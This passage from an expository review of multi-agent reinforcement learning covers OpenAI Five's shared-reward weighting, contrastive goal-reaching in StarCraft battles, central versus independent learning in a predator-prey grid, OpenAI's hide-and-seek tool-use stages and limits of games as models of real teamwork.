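A low weight $\tau$ on the team's shared reward helps heroes early in training learn to fight and collect gold, because more of each hero's reward comes from its own actions. A high $\tau$ encourages a hero to give up its own reward when the team gains more. OpenAI started both of its main training runs with $\tau$ at 0.3, then raised it to 0.8 in one and 1.0 in the other.

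In a separate comparison, heroes that shared no reward learned fastest at the very start, but heroes with a sharing weight of 0.5 soon did better. Berner and colleagues expected full sharing to be best late in training, but this comparison covered only the early stages.

OpenAI also trained a smaller version on wins and losses alone. It reached a rating of 155 on a scale where a random player scores 0, a scripted bot about 100 and the version that beat the champions 254. It learned much more slowly than the version with detailed rewards, but it did learn, unlike DeepMind's Quake agent trained only on match results.

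The discount factor may explain much of that difference. Berner and colleagues describe how far ahead an agent looks by its *horizon*,

$$H = \frac{\text{seconds per step}}{1-\gamma}.$$

The Quake agents took 15 steps a second with a discount of 0.99, which gave them a horizon of less than seven seconds. The Dota agent trained only on results had a horizon of about an hour, so a win kept roughly 45% of its value at the first step. The experiments also differed in other ways, such as OpenAI Five receiving lists of game data instead of images. Still, the Dota result shows that a team can learn from wins alone, given a long enough horizon and a great deal of practice.

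### Learning from a single stated goal

*Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (Nimonkar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) took a different approach to rare wins. Its method, independent contrastive reinforcement learning (ICRL), gives a team one goal and no rewards for smaller events. In small StarCraft battles, the goal was to reduce the enemies' total health to zero.

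The method learns from failures by treating whatever the team did achieve as if it had been the goal. Suppose a team loses a battle after reducing the enemies' health from 100 to 60. That battle is a successful example of how to reach 60. One network turns an agent's observation $o$ and action $a$ into a vector $\phi(o,a)$, and another turns a possible goal $g$ into a vector $\psi(g)$. The score for taking that action in pursuit of that goal is

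$$f(o,a,g) = -\lVert \phi(o,a) - \psi(g) \rVert.$$

Training brings the two vectors together when the team later reached $g$, and moves them apart for goals picked at random from other moments. The policy then chooses actions whose vectors are close to the real goal's vector. If the networks have learned how actions lead from 100 to 60 and from 60 to 30, they may also favour actions that lead towards zero before the team has ever won.

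The table shows the highest average win rate each method reached during training. IPPO resembles MAPPO but has no central critic. For both, the only reward was 1 for winning.

| Battle | ICRL | MAPPO | IPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three marines a side | 94% | 36% | 0% |
| Eight marines a side | 84% | 0% | 0% |
| Two stalkers and three zealots a side | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Three stalkers against five zealots | 95% | 0% | 0% |
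| Six hydralisks against eight zealots | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The standard methods' zero win rates support the claim that a reward given only for winning is too rare for them to learn from. They do not show that ICRL would beat those methods in their usual setting, where agents are also rewarded for damaging enemies. The researchers tried adding several kinds of random exploration to MAPPO in one battle, but this did not help it win.

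Total enemy health could be an indirect measure of progress, so Nimonkar and colleagues also ran a version whose goal was a complete example of the agents' observations, with every enemy at zero health and the other details copied from an arbitrary earlier moment. Agents given this goal did even better, although nobody had told them that enemy health was the part of the observation that mattered.

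ICRL's advantage was smaller in battles with random starting positions and unit types. MAPPO did better on average with five agents a side, and ICRL did better with ten. The researchers suspect that the random starts helped the other methods explore.

Capture the Flag would be a harder test of goal-reaching than these battles, in which the enemy teams did not learn and their health mostly fell on the way to victory. A flag carrier in that game may have to move away from its home base to help recover the team's own flag. Whether goal-reaching could replace DeepMind's thirteen weighted events is an open question.

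### Learning without central training

DeepMind did not compare its independently trained Quake agents with centrally trained ones. *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (Atif, Atif and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of training in a much simpler game, where two predators chase two prey on a small grid until they have made two captures.

An independent learner kept a table of values for its own five actions in each situation, while a central learner kept one table for its team's 25 combinations of actions. The researchers varied the animals' speed and stamina and ran every condition ten times, with 200,000 training games per run.

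Central learning did worse than independent learning in both roles. Predators trained with central learning took up to 18 steps longer to finish catching the prey, and prey trained with it were all caught up to 24 steps sooner. These results don't show that the independent predators coordinated, which Atif and colleagues tested separately.

One of their measures asks whether a pair achieves more than its members' separate contributions. Suppose two random predators make 2 captures in 100 steps, and each trained predator makes 5 when it hunts with a random partner. Each trained predator therefore adds 3. If the trained pair makes 9 captures, it adds 7, and the extra one comes from hunting together:

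$$(9-2) - (5-2) - (5-2) = 1.$$

A pair counted as coordinated only if it passed this test and also flanked prey or caught them together more often than random predators did. On the smaller grid, independent predators passed in only two settings, and they no longer passed in either once they stopped making occasional random moves. No pair passed on the larger grid.

The predators often arrived at a capture together, but usually from the same side. Two hunters that each chase the nearest prey would produce this pattern even if they ignored each other. The same doubt applies to the Quake agents that followed their teammates and to MLMove's flanks. Researchers could apply the pair test to DeepMind's fetch game by replacing one runner with an agent that moves at random.

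Central learning had one clear success, in a setting with faster prey. Centrally trained predators normally chose each action by averaging over what their partner might do. When both instead followed the highest-rated combination of actions in their shared table, they finished in 23.7 steps instead of 40.8. On the larger grid, this rule made them slower. In at least 80% of the situations they met, they had never tried the combination they rated best, so following the table often meant making an untested move.

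A small programming choice, how to break ties between actions, also affected which method looked better on the larger grid. When several actions have equal values, the usual code for independent learning picks the first one on the list, while the central learner picked one at random. When both methods broke ties at random, the winner changed in four of the six settings.

This study is good evidence that central learning does not guarantee coordination. It is weak evidence that independent learning produces coordination, because one predator could catch prey alone and the task never required teamwork. A version that needed two predators for each capture would be a much better test.

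AlphaStar, a larger system, shows why researchers still use central information. During training, Vinyals and colleagues included the opponent's view in the input to AlphaStar's value estimates. In an ablation against fixed opponents, the agent won 82% of games with this information and 22% without it. AlphaStar had no teammates, so the gain came from better estimates of who was winning rather than from coordination, but a central critic can help a team in the same way.

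OpenAI Five is also a poor test of independent learning because Dota 2 shows every player what any teammate can see. The five networks therefore received almost identical observations, and each had far more information about its teammates than a Quake agent has about a teammate on the opposite side of a maze.

### Competition and new strategies

The best-known evidence that competition produces complex behaviour comes from OpenAI's game of hide-and-seek. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) put one to three hiders and one to three seekers in an area with walls, movable boxes and ramps. At each step, hiders gained 1 point if no seeker could see any of them and lost 1 otherwise, while seekers received the opposite. The seekers had to stay still for the first 40% of the game while the hiders prepared.

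No reward mentioned boxes or ramps, but the teams learned to use them in this order:

1. Seekers chased hiders, and hiders ran away.
2. After about 25 million games, hiders built shelters from boxes and locked them in place.
3. After another 75 million, seekers used ramps to climb over the walls.
4. About 10 million games later, hiders moved the ramps to the edge of the area and locked them.
5. By 380 million games in total, seekers were climbing onto a box from a locked ramp and riding it to the shelter, which Baker and colleagues call "box surfing".
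6. Hiders responded by locking every box before they built their shelter.

Each strategy created a problem that made the next one worth learning. The agents did not need the population or evolving rewards used in the Quake work, but they used a central critic that received information about the whole game. They also received feedback at every step once the chase began, which made learning easier than a single result at the end would have.

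Each hider often carried a different box to the building site. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36% more. Baker and colleagues take this as evidence that larger teams divided the work. But two hiders who ignored each other might also lock more boxes than one, so these figures don't establish how much the teams coordinated.

Baker and colleagues expect no major strategies beyond these six stages without changes to the game. Fewer strategies appeared when they reduced the random variation between games, and training failed completely when they used much less data for each update. Competition therefore needed a rich environment and a great deal of computation to produce even these six stages.

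Box surfing also depended on a quirk of the simulation, which let agents propel themselves while holding the box they stood on, even without touching the ground. Competitive training reinforces any method that works, including one that would be useless outside the simulator.

The skills did not transfer well either. Baker and colleagues gave the trained agents five new tasks with the same kinds of objects. The agents did somewhat better than untrained ones on three tasks that involved navigation, memory or placing boxes. But they learned to build a shelter around an object slightly more slowly than agents that started from scratch, despite having built shelters in millions of games.

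StarCraft gives another reason for caution. AlphaStar's agents performed very badly without human examples, because an untrained agent is unlikely to find by chance the long series of moves needed to build and use a new type of army. Competition can push agents towards a better strategy only if they sometimes try something close to it.

### Teams of language models

Language-model agents start with knowledge from human text, so their starting point is closer to AlphaStar's than to the Quake agents'. Sun and colleagues describe teams of such agents as a promising direction for coordination research.

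Existing experiments provide only indirect evidence on the four claims. *Avalon-M1* shows that a team reward can change how agents divide their work, but its teammates were copies of one model, so it doesn't show whether varied partners make such a team more robust. In *Beyond Division of Labor*, clearer roles did not produce better first answers, so, as with the predators, apparent teamwork did not prove that the team benefited from it.

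Methods from the simpler games could provide more direct tests. Researchers could train one group of language-model agents with copies of a single model and another with several different models, then test both groups with a model that neither had trained with. They could also replace one member with a much weaker agent, as in the pair test, to see whether a good result came from the team or from one capable member.

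### What the games leave out

Games are useful for studying teams because researchers can record what every player saw, replace one teammate while keeping everything else the same, and repeat a match thousands of times. No one can do this with a rescue crew or a company. The games also pose problems that real teams face, such as partial information and uncertainty about who deserves credit. Forgetting old opponents and depending on familiar partners have appeared in several games with very different rules, so these problems are unlikely to be specific to Quake.

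The comparison is limited because the designers remove many of the things that make real teamwork difficult. Sun and colleagues define coordination to include resolving conflicts of interest, but players on a game team usually share the same goal. OpenAI could make its agents weigh everyone's success equally by raising the team-spirit weight to 1, but a manager cannot do that with employees. Conflicting interests change behaviour even in games. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, predators stopped sending messages once another predator's arrival would have reduced their own share of the reward.

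Goals in games are also stable. A captured flag counts the same in the first match and the last, while a real team may learn halfway through a project that its client wants something else. OpenAI had difficulty even with changes to the rules and its own software, and modified its trained network more than twenty times in ten months to keep up. When it later trained a new agent from scratch on the final version, that agent won more than 98% of its games against the old one. Modifying the old agent had saved a great deal of retraining, but its earlier learning had apparently left it with lasting weaknesses.

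Mistakes in a game do little lasting harm, because a defeated player returns in the next match at the latest. Agents learn by making enormous numbers of mistakes, and in hide-and-seek they played 25 million games before they first built shelters. A human team that held ten exercises a day would need almost 7,000 years to complete that many. Real teams must learn from far fewer attempts, and some errors are too dangerous to make even once.

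A simulator can supply the missing practice, but only for situations its designers know how to model. The boat teams that learned maritime Capture the Flag met winds and currents that their simulator lacked. Berner and colleagues predict success for their methods only in zero-sum contests between two teams where computers can run hundreds of thousands of copies at once, and few teams outside games work under those conditions.
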